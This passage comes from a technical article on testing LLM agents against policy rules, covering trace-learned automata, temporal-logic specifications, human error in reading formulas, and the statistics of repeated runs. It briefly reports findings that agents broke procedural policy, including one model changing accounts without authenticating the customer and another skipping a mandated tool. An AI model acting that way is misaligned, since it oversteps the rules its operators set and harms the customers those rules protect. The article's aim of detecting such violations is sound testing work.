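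In the last step, the program uses in-order matching to compare a new run with the reference it has derived from several runs. Suppose the search dialog appears in the new run but the main window never does. The run reaches four of the five essential states, a coverage of 80%, and fails because the usual threshold is 100%. The program also reports the missing state.

The program treats a state as optional only if at least one training run lacks it. If a loading screen appears in 80% of correct runs, there is a 51% chance that three training runs all contain it, in which case the program would require it in every later run. With ten training runs, the chance is 11%.

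### The VS Code study

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 28 runs of an agent using a custom VS Code extension. They simulated a product bug by running the agent on a second virtual machine without the extension. Three passing runs served as training data. Of the other 25 runs, 11 passed and 14 failed. The simulated bug caused 11 of the failures, and agent errors caused the other 3. The method classified all 25 runs correctly. The agent's own reports of success or failure had an accuracy of 82.2% and a recall of 60.0%.

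The figures for the agent's reports can't come from these 25 runs alone. Each run counts for 4 percentage points, so the accuracy could be 80% or 84% but not 82.2%. The paper also reports only two runs that the agent misjudged, which would give an accuracy of 92%. The size of the method's advantage is therefore unclear.

A perfect score on 25 runs is also limited evidence. A method that wrongly rejects one correct run in five would still accept all 11 passing runs about 9% of the time. The product bugs all came from removing an extension, which is likely to remove a screen that the task needs, and the method checks for those screens. A bug that adds a harmful step would be a harder test. The researchers call the study preliminary and note that it uses one synthetic scenario and that some categories contain a single run.

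The method was less successful at explaining failures. It correctly attributed 8 of the 11 product bugs and 1 of the 3 agent errors, for a total of 9 out of 14. Answering "product bug" every time would have been correct for 11 of them. The paper reports an F1 score of 52.2% for recognising agent errors, but finding only one of the three errors limits F1 to 50%, so this doesn't match the counts either.

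Mittal and Sharma add that the method checks the order of states but not how long they last. A run in which a loading screen hangs for several minutes would pass as long as the agent eventually finished.

### Essential calls in the refund example

The refund agent has no screenshots, but a program can merge the states that follow the same call. The results below are worked out from the published method, not taken from an experiment. Training on R1 to R3 gives this graph:

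| After | The next call can be |
|---|---|
| Start | `verify` (R1, R3) or `lookup` (R2) |
| `verify` | `lookup` (R1, R3) or `confirm` (R2) |
| `lookup` | `confirm` (R1, R3), `verify` (R2) or `lookup` (R3) |
| `confirm` | `refund` |
| `refund` | `email` |

All three training runs include an identity check, but the graph also contains the path `lookup`, `confirm`, `refund`, `email`, which has none. This path begins like R2 and continues like R1. No training run took it, but it is the sequence in R5. Because this path skips `verify`, the identity check is no longer essential. Another path skips `lookup`, so only `confirm`, `refund` and `email` remain essential.

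The table shows how the verdicts depend on the training runs.

| Run | Status | Trained on R1–R3 | Trained on R1 and R3 | Trained on R1–R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| R2 | Correct | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| R3 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| R4 | Correct: customer declines | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| R5 | Faulty: no identity check | Accept | Reject | Accept |
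| R6 | Faulty: pays twice | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| R7 | Faulty: customer answered no | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| R8 | Faulty: never attempts the task | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Trained on R1 and R3 alone, the method treats all five calls as essential, in the order of R1, so it rejects the correct run R2. Adding R2 to the training set fixes that but makes the method miss R5. Adding R4 makes the refund optional, which removes the last false alarm but also makes the method accept a run in which the customer says yes and the agent never pays the refund.

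Adding training runs can only relax this model, because each new run may add paths that avoid a call that was essential before. R6 and R7 will pass no matter which correct runs the developer adds, since both contain all of R1's calls in order and end with R1's last call. The error on R5, however, comes from merging the training runs, because none of them would match R5 if the program kept them as separate references.

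The method also depends on the training runs being correct. R5 would pass a check of the shop's database, and if the developer then trained on R1, R3 and R5, the identity check would become optional in the learned model. This risk is realistic, since Cao and colleagues found violations in at least 27% of the successful runs they examined on τ-bench.

### What a state should contain

Merging states by the last call treats a lookup before the identity check and a lookup after it as the same state. States that record more information can distinguish the two. For example, each state could record whether the customer has passed the check, whether the agent has read the order, how the customer answered, how many refunds the agent has made and whether it has sent the email.

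If the program trains on R1 to R4 with these states, every path passes through "identity checked and order read", whichever step came first. R5 fails because it never reaches that state. R6 ends with two refunds and R7 with a refund after a refusal. No training run ended in either state, so both fail. R8 fails too, and all eight verdicts are correct.

This assumes that a run has to match only one path through the essential states. Sharma and colleagues describe the matching that way, but their pseudocode measures coverage against the states of all paths together, so R1 would fail because it never reaches the states that follow a refusal. A developer whose task has several valid endings therefore needs to compare a run with each path separately.

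The richer states work because they contain the facts that the shop's policy depends on. Someone still has to choose those facts, which is part of the work of writing a specification. Too much detail also causes errors. If the states counted lookups, a correct run with three would fail because no training run had more than two. Richer states also don't make up for missing examples. Without R2 in the training set, the program would require the state "identity checked, order not yet read", which R2 never reaches.

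### The limits of correct examples

These problems are instances of a general one that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. His abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes a learner that receives one example at a time and guesses the underlying set of sequences after each. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and stops changing. Gold proved that no learner given only sequences from the set can succeed for every regular language (a set of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise). *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains that the same is true of any class that includes all finite sets of sequences and at least one infinite set.

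Repeated lookups show the difficulty. Suppose the shop either limits the number of lookups per run or allows any number. A learner that has seen up to three lookups might guess that there is no limit. If the limit is three, no correct run will contradict that guess. A more cautious learner could always set its limit at the highest number seen so far, but it would never be right if there is no limit. A four-lookup run labelled as faulty would rule out "no limit". Gold found that examples labelled as correct or incorrect are enough to learn even a larger class, the context-sensitive languages.

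More recent work has found that generating sequences is easier than identifying the whole set. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes surprisingly general positive results for generation by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Generation could help a program produce new correct runs, but a tester needs to recognise incorrect ones.

Gold's result rules out guaranteed exact learning, not useful approximations. But a program that learns from correct runs needs some principle to stop it from choosing one of two useless models, one that accepts everything and one that accepts only the training runs. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, exclude both by limiting the size of the model and then making it as strict as possible. Let P be the set of training runs and L(A) the set of runs that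 an automaton A accepts. Given a size limit n, the program looks for an automaton A such that:

- A has at most n states and P ⊆ L(A).
- No automaton B with at most n states satisfies P ⊆ L(B) ⊂ L(A).

The second condition means that no other automaton of the permitted size accepts all the training runs while rejecting everything this one rejects and more. If n = 1, the automaton has to accept everything, and if n is large enough, it accepts only the training runs. The developer has to choose a value in between, and can't tell from the training runs which one is right.

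### Merging states in agent traces

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) also merges by the last call. It applies this method to twelve public datasets and gets graphs with only 7 to 43 states. It checks a new run differently, requiring every step to follow an edge of the graph, so a run can't contain arbitrary extra calls.

In the refund example, a graph trained on R1 to R3 rejects R6, because no training run has one refund directly after another. It still accepts R5 and R7 and rejects R4. These results assume that each training run occurs at least twice in the log, because the method drops most transitions that occur only once.

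The researchers altered real sequences to test how many the graphs would reject. On eight datasets, the graphs rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled sequences. They rejected 77 to 100% of sequences with one call replaced, inserted or swapped with its neighbour, depending on the dataset. A missing call, which is the fault in R5, was the hardest change to detect, with rejection rates of 61 to 98%.

Older algorithms use different rules for merging states. K-tails, from 1972, merges two states if the same sequences of up to k steps can follow them. With k = 1, it keeps the two kinds of lookup apart in R1 to R3, because `verify` follows one and either `confirm` or another `lookup` follows the other. The resulting graph rejects R5, but it accepts only the three training runs, so a third lookup would cause a false alarm.

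RPNI and EDSM, two algorithms from the 1990s, use examples of incorrect runs to determine when to stop merging states. Without such examples, EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepts any run, while RPNI left as many as 63,897 states on the agent datasets. Cho and colleagues' model avoids both outcomes because it always has one more state than there are distinct calls, but this fixed rule is also why it accepts R5.

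They also calculate how many runs are enough to observe every transition. If there are r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then the program finds them all with probability at least 1 − δ after

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent runs. For the coding agent SWE-agent, with r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 693 runs. The researchers consider the bound conservative, but it suggests that 2 to 10 runs will miss many rare but correct variations.

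These graphs describe what agents do, which may differ from what they should do, because the training data include failed runs. Checking whether a run fits the graph predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. The graph can help to predict failure, but only with labelled examples. The researchers trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures, using features such as how improbable each step was, and it reached an AUROC of 0.80 on SWE-agent and 0.94 on the dataset where it did best.

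### Learning probabilities

Some methods also learn how often each step occurs. Alergia merges two states if the observed frequencies of what follows them are statistically compatible. The result is a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each edge. Different calls usually follow a lookup made before the identity check and one made after it, so the algorithm can separate the two if it has enough runs. A few runs often provide too little evidence.

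*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies Alergia to an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. The agent's shell commands are too varied to compare directly, so a language model first sorts them and their outputs into categories, then merges categories with similar meanings and labels every step. The researchers use the resulting Markov chains to explain the agent's strategy, but haven't tested whether the chains can be used to check that a run is correct.

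Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, automate the choice of what a state contains. The developer selects variables to record at each tool call, such as a step counter or a flag that shows whether tests have passed. The program then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. It chooses the questions that best predict the agent's next tool, measured by information gain:

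IG(B, π) = H(B) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁)

B is a set of recorded situations, which the question π divides into B₀ and B₁. H is the entropy of the next tool, measured in bits, and is 0 when the next tool is certain.

R1 to R3 contain four situations directly after a lookup. The next call is `confirm` in two of them, `verify` in one and `lookup` in one, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Splitting on whether the customer has passed the identity check separates the `verify` case from the other three, which have an entropy of 0.92 bits. The gain is 1.5 − ¾ × 0.92 = 0.81 bits. The program could therefore pick out the identity check as relevant, provided the developer recorded it.

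Next, the program estimates the probability that calling tool a in state s leads to state s′:

P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

C counts how often each combination occurred. The resulting model is a Markov decision process, which gives probabilities for the results of tool calls but leaves the choice of tool open. The model checker Storm then calculates the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure across all ways of choosing tools.

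The program can also flag unusual runs. It multiplies the probabilities along a run and raises an alarm if the product is much lower than in past runs. The product shrinks as a run gets longer, so the program compares a run in progress with past runs at the same number of steps.

This score can miss rare mistakes because P measures how common a tool's result was, not how common it was to call the tool. Suppose only one past run skipped the identity check, and the refund went through. If another run does the same, that step has a probability of 1.

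Koohestani and colleagues tested their prototype on 1,000 ordinary traces of random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reads and writes, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. The paper gives no rates. The researchers suspect that some states were too broad. They had designed a procedure to split such states but had not yet implemented it.

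### Mining temporal rules

A program can also derive temporal formulas from passing runs, which is called specification mining. A simple method fills templates with every possible combination of events and keeps the formulas that hold in all the runs.

The refund agent's five tools can fill the precedence template, "s comes before any p", in 20 ways. The template "p occurs at most once" adds five more candidates. Of these 25 rules, 12 hold in all of R1 to R4:

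- `verify` comes before any `confirm`, `refund` or `email`.
- `lookup` comes before any `confirm`, `refund` or `email`.
- `confirm` comes before any `refund` or `email`.
- `verify`, `confirm`, `refund` and `email` each occur at most once.

Together, these rules reject R5, R6 and R8 and miss only R7, which has the same tool names as R1. Given the same training data and tool names, the essential-state method missed three faulty runs. Mining does better on R5 because it tests each rule on whole runs, so it never joins the start of one run to the end of another. It catches R6 only because someone included the template that limits repetition.

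But some of the 12 rules reflect coincidences in the examples. One rule requires `confirm` before any `email`, but if the order is too old for a refund, the agent should email the customer without asking for confirmation. The limit on `verify` would reject a second identity check after a customer mistypes a password. With only R1 to R3 as examples, the program would also keep the rule that a refund must come before any email, and R4 would fail.

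One version of Roy and colleagues' method searches for LTLf formulas without templates, again limiting their size and preferring strict ones. That preference can also turn coincidences into rules. For example, R1 to R3 all satisfy `F refund`, so the method could add this requirement to make a specification stricter, even though an agent shouldn't issue a refund when the customer declines.

Developers can inspect mined formulas one at a time and delete those that are wrong. This is harder with a graph, where removing the edge from `lookup` to `confirm` would block R5 but also R1 and R3. However, developers need the shop's policy to know that an identity check is required before a refund while a confirmation is not required before an email, because they can't learn this from the examples alone.

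## Obtaining rules and checking that they are right

Someone who knows the policy has to decide which temporal rules are right, whether developers write them by hand or mine them from runs. Experiments suggest that even specialists can't do this reliably by reading the formulas.

### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a robotics researcher made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They had 90 students write questions and answer each other's, which showed where people went wrong. They then asked three more groups a selection of these questions.

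| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The researchers had selected questions that produced many misunderstandings, and the students could check a formula's syntax but not its meaning. Error rates may therefore be lower for ordinary rules written with better tools.

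The most common writing mistake was to leave out "always". If a developer writes `refund → O verify` instead of `G(refund → O verify)`, the formula applies only to the first event. None of the eight example runs starts with a refund, so the formula accepts all of them, including R5, which has no identity check. People also added operators that don't belong, as in `(G red) U ¬red` for a panel of coloured lights. The paper calls this formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of "until" it is true whenever the red light is off at the first event. When reading formulas, half of the first group and nine of the eleven students in the last group confused "until" with "weak until" at least once.

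A reviewer of a specification needs to know whether every run that satisfies the rules is acceptable, which is harder than knowing what one formula means. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 people, most of whom had little or no experience of formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's moves written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

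Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

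Participants preferred English translations of the symbols, but neither the translations nor a decision tree measurably improved accuracy. So the notation is only part of the difficulty. A reader also has to imagine a run that obeys every rule and still goes wrong.

### Extracting rules from prompts

An agent's instructions often state its policy, so a language model can extract the rules from them. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that extracts rules from the system prompt and tool descriptions. The rules cover the agent's messages, the order of its actions, forbidden pairs of tool calls and permitted arguments. It prompts the model to extract only rules that the text states explicitly. AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state for each task. A language model then judges each trace against the rules and predictions.

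The researchers applied it to 424 traces from τ²-Bench, with GPT-5 mini as both extractor and judge. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Many were minor. The most frequent was sending the customer a message together with a tool call, which the policy forbids. Claude did this 449 times, in 128 of its 140 runs. In 7 instances, o4-mini changed an account without authenticating the customer, a more serious failure that neither of the other two models showed. All three agent models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a check on the outcome can miss procedural violations.

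The researchers checked small samples by hand, all from the telecom domain:

| What they checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported violations of the message rules | 13 | All were real |
| Extracted rules | 10 | 9 matched the prompt and 1 lacked a condition |
| Passages of the prompt | 10 | 9 appeared in the rules |

If one reported violation in five were wrong, a sample of 13 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. The annotators also saw the tool's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Only two of the sampled evaluations reported no violations, so the check provides almost no evidence about violations the tool missed. The missing condition also matters because a rule without its exception rejects correct runs.

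Judging compliance with the rules is a separate source of error. In the airline domain, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about messages and 36 about transitions, and checks each group in a single model call. Alamdari and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. A developer could keep the extraction step but check the ordering rules with a monitor.

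The predicted plans should be used more cautiously than the extracted rules. In one airline run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate reservations. The agent did so, and the database ended in the correct state. AgentPex still reported a violation, because its predicted plan included fetching the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That step may be good practice, but Sharma, Barke and Zorn cite no sentence in the airline's policy that requires it. Comparing a run with a predicted plan can therefore cause the same false alarms as comparing it with a reference run.

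### Translating English into formulas

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates three of the steps in turning an English rule into a formula. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders, so that a sentence becomes "prop1 until prop2". Translation turns this into a formula. Grounding matches each placeholder to something the system can observe. In one of the paper's examples, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become `search(wine_glass)`.

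Earlier studies often reported accuracies above 90%, but mostly for sentences that already contained placeholders. A later benchmark covers all the steps and gives each formula one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it. Existing systems did well at lifting and translation but struggled with grounding.

A grounding error can make an otherwise correct rule fail. `G(refund → O consent)` has the right structure to ban refunds without the customer's consent. But if `consent` is true for any call to `confirm`, whatever the customer's answer, the rule accepts R7.

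Automatic checks can remove some bad formulas. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, use a program to test whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some sequence makes it true, and non-trivial, meaning that some sequence also makes it false. They trained a translation model with these tests as part of its reward, and 86% of its formulas passed. Only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. The program tests equivalence of two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ by checking that no sequence satisfies

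φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂

So about two thirds of the formulas that passed the first tests still differed in meaning from the reference. Some may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The translator was a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, so the 28% shouldn't be taken as the rate for current frontier models. But the gap shows that testing for satisfiability and non-triviality reveals little about whether a formula has the right meaning. For example, `refund → O verify`, which omits "always", passes both tests.

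Another check is to translate the formula back into English. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) does this with fixed templates when building its benchmark, so G φ becomes "always φ holds". A template can't introduce a misunderstanding, and a reader may notice if "always" is missing. However, the results at Lincoln Laboratory suggest readers would still overlook many faults.

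There is one encouraging experiment on agent policies. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for τ-bench's shop from the policy text. With these rules, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.11% of the tasks within the policy, the same share as with the hand-written rules. The generated rules contained some redundant checks. The test covered only one agent model and one benchmark of ordinary customers. The matching scores show only that the two sets of rules had the same effect on these tasks, and the hand-written rules themselves depart from the policy in places, for example by accepting a made-up gift card.

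Results for other formal languages are less encouraging. The review by Dantas and colleagues cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The review gives the lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main claims, so such figures could change considerably.

### Testing a specification on altered runs

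Since neither review nor automatic translation is reliable, developers should test a specification as they would test a program. The six refund rules written so far are:

1. `G(refund → O verify)`
2. `G(refund → O confirm)`
3. `G(refund → ¬X F refund)`
4. `F email`
5. `F lookup`
6. `G(declined → (¬refund W accepted))`

The first two tests check that the rules accept known good runs and reject a run in which the agent does nothing useful. These rules pass both, since they accept R1 to R4 and reject R8. The third test changes one thing at a time in a good run. The table does this for R1, in which the customer agrees to the refund. The verdicts follow from the formulas, not from a published experiment.

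| Change to R1 | Resulting calls | Acceptable to the shop? | Verdict of the six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop `verify` | lookup, confirm, refund, email | No | Reject |
| Drop `lookup` | verify, confirm, refund, email | No | Reject |
| Drop `confirm` | verify, lookup, refund, email | No | Reject |
| Drop `refund` | verify, lookup, confirm, email | No | **Accept** |
| Drop `email` | verify, lookup, confirm, refund | No | Reject |
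| Swap calls 1 and 2 | lookup, verify, confirm, refund, email | Yes | Accept |
| Swap calls 2 and 3 | verify, confirm, lookup, refund, email | Unclear | Accept |
| Swap calls 3 and 4 | verify, lookup, refund, confirm, email | No | Reject |
| Swap calls 4 and 5 | verify, lookup, confirm, email, refund | No | **Accept** |
| Repeat `verify` | verify, verify, lookup, confirm, refund, email | Yes | Accept |
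| Repeat `lookup` | verify, lookup, lookup, confirm, refund, email | Yes | Accept |
| Repeat `confirm` | verify, lookup, confirm, confirm, refund, email | Yes | Accept |
| Repeat `refund` | verify, lookup, confirm, refund, refund, email | No | Reject |
| Repeat `email` | verify, lookup, confirm, refund, email, email | Unclear | Accept |
| Change the answer to no | verify, lookup, confirm, refund, email | No | Reject |

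The rules miss two of these faults: the agent never pays although the customer said yes, or it sends the closing email before the payment. Two more rules catch them:

7. `G(accepted → F refund)`
8. `G(refund → F email)`

Some altered runs are not faulty, such as R2, which swaps the first two calls, and R3, which repeats the lookup. Someone therefore has to label the altered runs before the verdicts are meaningful. Producing R7, the last row, requires changing a tool's result instead of a call.

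Altering a single good run is also not enough to test every rule separately. Once rule 8 is added, no altered version of R1 tests rule 4 by itself, because both rules reject R1 when the email is missing. R4 has no refund, so removing its email does test rule 4 by itself.

Developers should apply the changes to recorded traces so that the test also exposes faulty predicates, such as the keyword list that matched no payments.

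### Looking for contradictory rules

R1 satisfies all eight rules, so the set as a whole is satisfiable. Two rules can still conflict in a particular situation. Suppose the customer agrees to a refund and changes their mind before the agent pays:

`verify, lookup, confirm (yes), confirm (no), email`

Rule 7 requires a refund because the customer said yes, while rule 6 forbids one because they then said no. The agent can satisfy both only if the customer agrees again. To find such conflicts, developers can list situations that should be possible, write each as a formula, and use a program to check whether any run satisfies both that formula and all the rules.

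A second yes after the payment causes another conflict, this time between rule 7, which would demand another refund, and rule 3. A revised rule 7 avoids both problems:

`G(accepted → (O refund ∨ F(refund ∨ declined)))`

After a yes, the agent must have paid already, pay later, or receive a refusal. R1 to R4 still pass, and R1 without its refund still fails.

### Asking an expert about examples

Someone who knows the shop's business should decide the two unclear rows in the table, which are whether the agent can ask the customer to confirm before it has read the order and whether a second closing email matters. They don't need to know formal logic to answer. If they say that a customer can't agree to an amount nobody has looked up, the developer adds `G(confirm → O lookup)`.

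Some readers in a study by Greenman's team thought a formula meant that a light blinks forever, which is true of only some traces that satisfy it. The researchers think these readers might have noticed the mistake if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example executions beside a specification and having people choose between specifications, though they haven't tested whether either helps. People in their study readily called specifications valid, so it also seems sensible to hide the program's verdict until the expert has answered.

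When a developer can't decide between two formulas, the equivalence test can supply the most useful examples, which are runs that satisfy one formula and violate the other. These runs show what the choice depends on. R7 is such a run for the two meanings of `consent`, and the expert only has to say whether the agent should have paid in it.

### When a rule and a plausible run disagree

Before attributing a violation to the agent or the rule, developers should check that the trace is complete and that the predicates labelled it correctly. They can then check the rule's source, which is why each rule should be stored with the policy sentence it translates. AgentPex's prompt for ordering rules already includes an instruction to quote that sentence exactly. If no sentence supports the rule, as with the rule on repeatedly fetching reservations, the violation is weak evidence that the run was wrong.

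A run can break a correctly translated rule and still look harmless. AgentPex found 11 cases in which Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. In one example, Claude added $248 and $259 correctly. It still broke the rule, but the policy's owner may not mind. Sharma, Barke and Zorn suggest that prompts should distinguish mandatory rules from advice. If the owner decides that using the calculator is only advisable, the developer should change the prompt as well as the rule. Otherwise the tests would no longer match the agent's instructions.

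Frequent violations are a poor reason to remove a rule. Claude broke the rule against combining messages with tool calls in 91% of its runs, so a team that revised its rules to fit Claude would have dropped it. But GPT-4.1 broke it only 29 times and o4-mini never did, so agents could follow it.

A developer should therefore revise a rule only for a reason that the policy's owner would accept without seeing how the agent behaved, and the revision should allow no more than that reason requires. For example, rule 5, `F lookup`, wrongly rejects a run that ends after a failed identity check. Deleting the rule would fix the false alarm but also let R8 pass again. The developer can instead use a predicate `failed` for an unsuccessful identity check and write `F lookup ∨ F failed`, which accepts that run and still rejects R8.

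After each revision, the developer should recheck the whole labelled collection, including the altered runs, and add the run that prompted the change. The developer should also set aside some labelled runs and not look at them while writing the rules. If the specification does much worse on those runs, its rules fit the examples used to write them better than they fit the policy.

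## Testing over repeated runs and model changes

A check against a specification covers one run, but the same agent may behave differently on the next. To learn how often an agent breaks a rule, a developer has to run it many times and count the violations. In *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, Sheffler gave his weather system the same two-message script ten times in each of two configurations. All 10 runs satisfied his assertions when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7 of 10 did when the greeting and farewell agents used the small model Llama 3.2.

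### What ten clean runs show

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out smaller rates.

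| To show a failure rate below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The weaker configuration's true failure rate is also uncertain. For 3 failures in 10 runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 11% to 60%.

Fisher's exact test shows whether the two configurations differ by more than chance would explain. There were 3 failures in 20 runs. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that all three would fall in the second group of ten is

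C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 120 / 1,140 ≈ 0.105

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Counting the equally extreme case in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The small model may well be worse, and the trace of the wrong handover shows a real mistake, but these counts alone don't establish a difference. With the same proportions in 20 runs each (0 and 6 failures), the p-value would be 0.02.

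A model learned from traces can hide the uncertainty that remains after a few runs without a failure. Koohestani and colleagues treat unobserved transitions as absent, so after ten such runs the probability of failure in their model would be zero.

### Independent runs and different tasks

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists ways this assumption can fail. A provider may cache its replies, so ten runs could be ten copies of one. Rate limits may slow later calls and change what the tools return. The provider may also update the model during the test.

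Even if the assumption holds, the result applies only to the tasks in the test. Sheffler's script has no goodbye in it, so nothing in it calls for the farewell agent. The assertion about farewells could hold vacuously in every run, so 299 runs of this script would not show whether the agent handles farewells correctly.

Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For a task with c successes in m runs, the estimates are:

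pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, the estimated chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 99%, and the estimated chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 29%. A high pass@k is useful for a coding agent if tests can identify the attempt that worked. Pass^k is more relevant to a refund agent because it pays out real money on every attempt.

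One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 15.5% on all five of five attempts (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be about 0.5%, so the agent must solve some tasks far more reliably than others.

This affects how a developer should divide a testing budget. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), which indicates how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks instead of between repeated runs of one task. With m runs on each of t tasks, the results tell us about as much about new tasks as this many independent runs would:

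t × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If the ICC is 0.5, 300 runs split evenly across 30 tasks give about as much information about the average failure rate as 55 independent runs. One run on each of 300 tasks would give a better estimate of the average failure rate across customers. But it wouldn't show which tasks the agent handles inconsistently, so a test suite needs both many different tasks and repeated runs.

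### A regression procedure

For the refund agent, a regression test could follow these steps:

1. Fix a set of tasks with scripted customers, including some who decline the refund and some who fail the identity check.
2. Before running anything, choose the number of runs, the highest acceptable failure rate for each rule and the smallest increase that matters.
3. Run the old and new versions in the same period and in random order, so that a change in a tool or server affects both.
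4. For each rule, count how often its condition arose and how often the agent broke it, and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate.
5. Compare the versions and read the trace of every violation.
6. Repeat the test after each change to the model, prompt or tools.

The count in step 4 determines how many runs the test needs. If customers refuse in one run out of ten, collecting 299 refusals takes about 2,990 runs. Scripting the customer to refuse in every run reduces this to 299.

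Bhardwaj lets a test return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and more runs are needed. If the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

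Comparing two versions takes even more runs. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, each version needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. Here z₁ = 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes 150 runs per version, and a rise from 1% to 3% takes 835.

Small improvements on a benchmark are just as hard to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from single passes over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points when the agent and settings stayed the same. With typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows their recommendations to repeat each task and calculate the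 sample size in advance.

Running both versions on the same tasks also allows a paired comparison. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each such task is equally likely to favour either one. With 8 tasks favouring the old version and 2 the new, the two-sided p-value is 0.11. The test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The researchers therefore repeated some runs.

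Testing more rules raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tests on eight rules are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. To account for this, Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With eight rules, the smallest must be at most 0.05/8, the next at most 0.05/7, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

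Some violations can justify blocking a release without a significance test. If the agent issues even one refund without an identity check, it has broken the rule, and the shop may reasonably block the new version. Statistics can help show whether that version caused the problem, since the old one may have had the same fault without showing it in ten runs.

The cost of repeated runs varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per complex run. In his own experiment, he made 7,605 short runs for $227, about 3 cents each. Developers can recheck stored traces at almost no cost when they change a rule, but they need new runs when they change the model.

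### Stopping a test early

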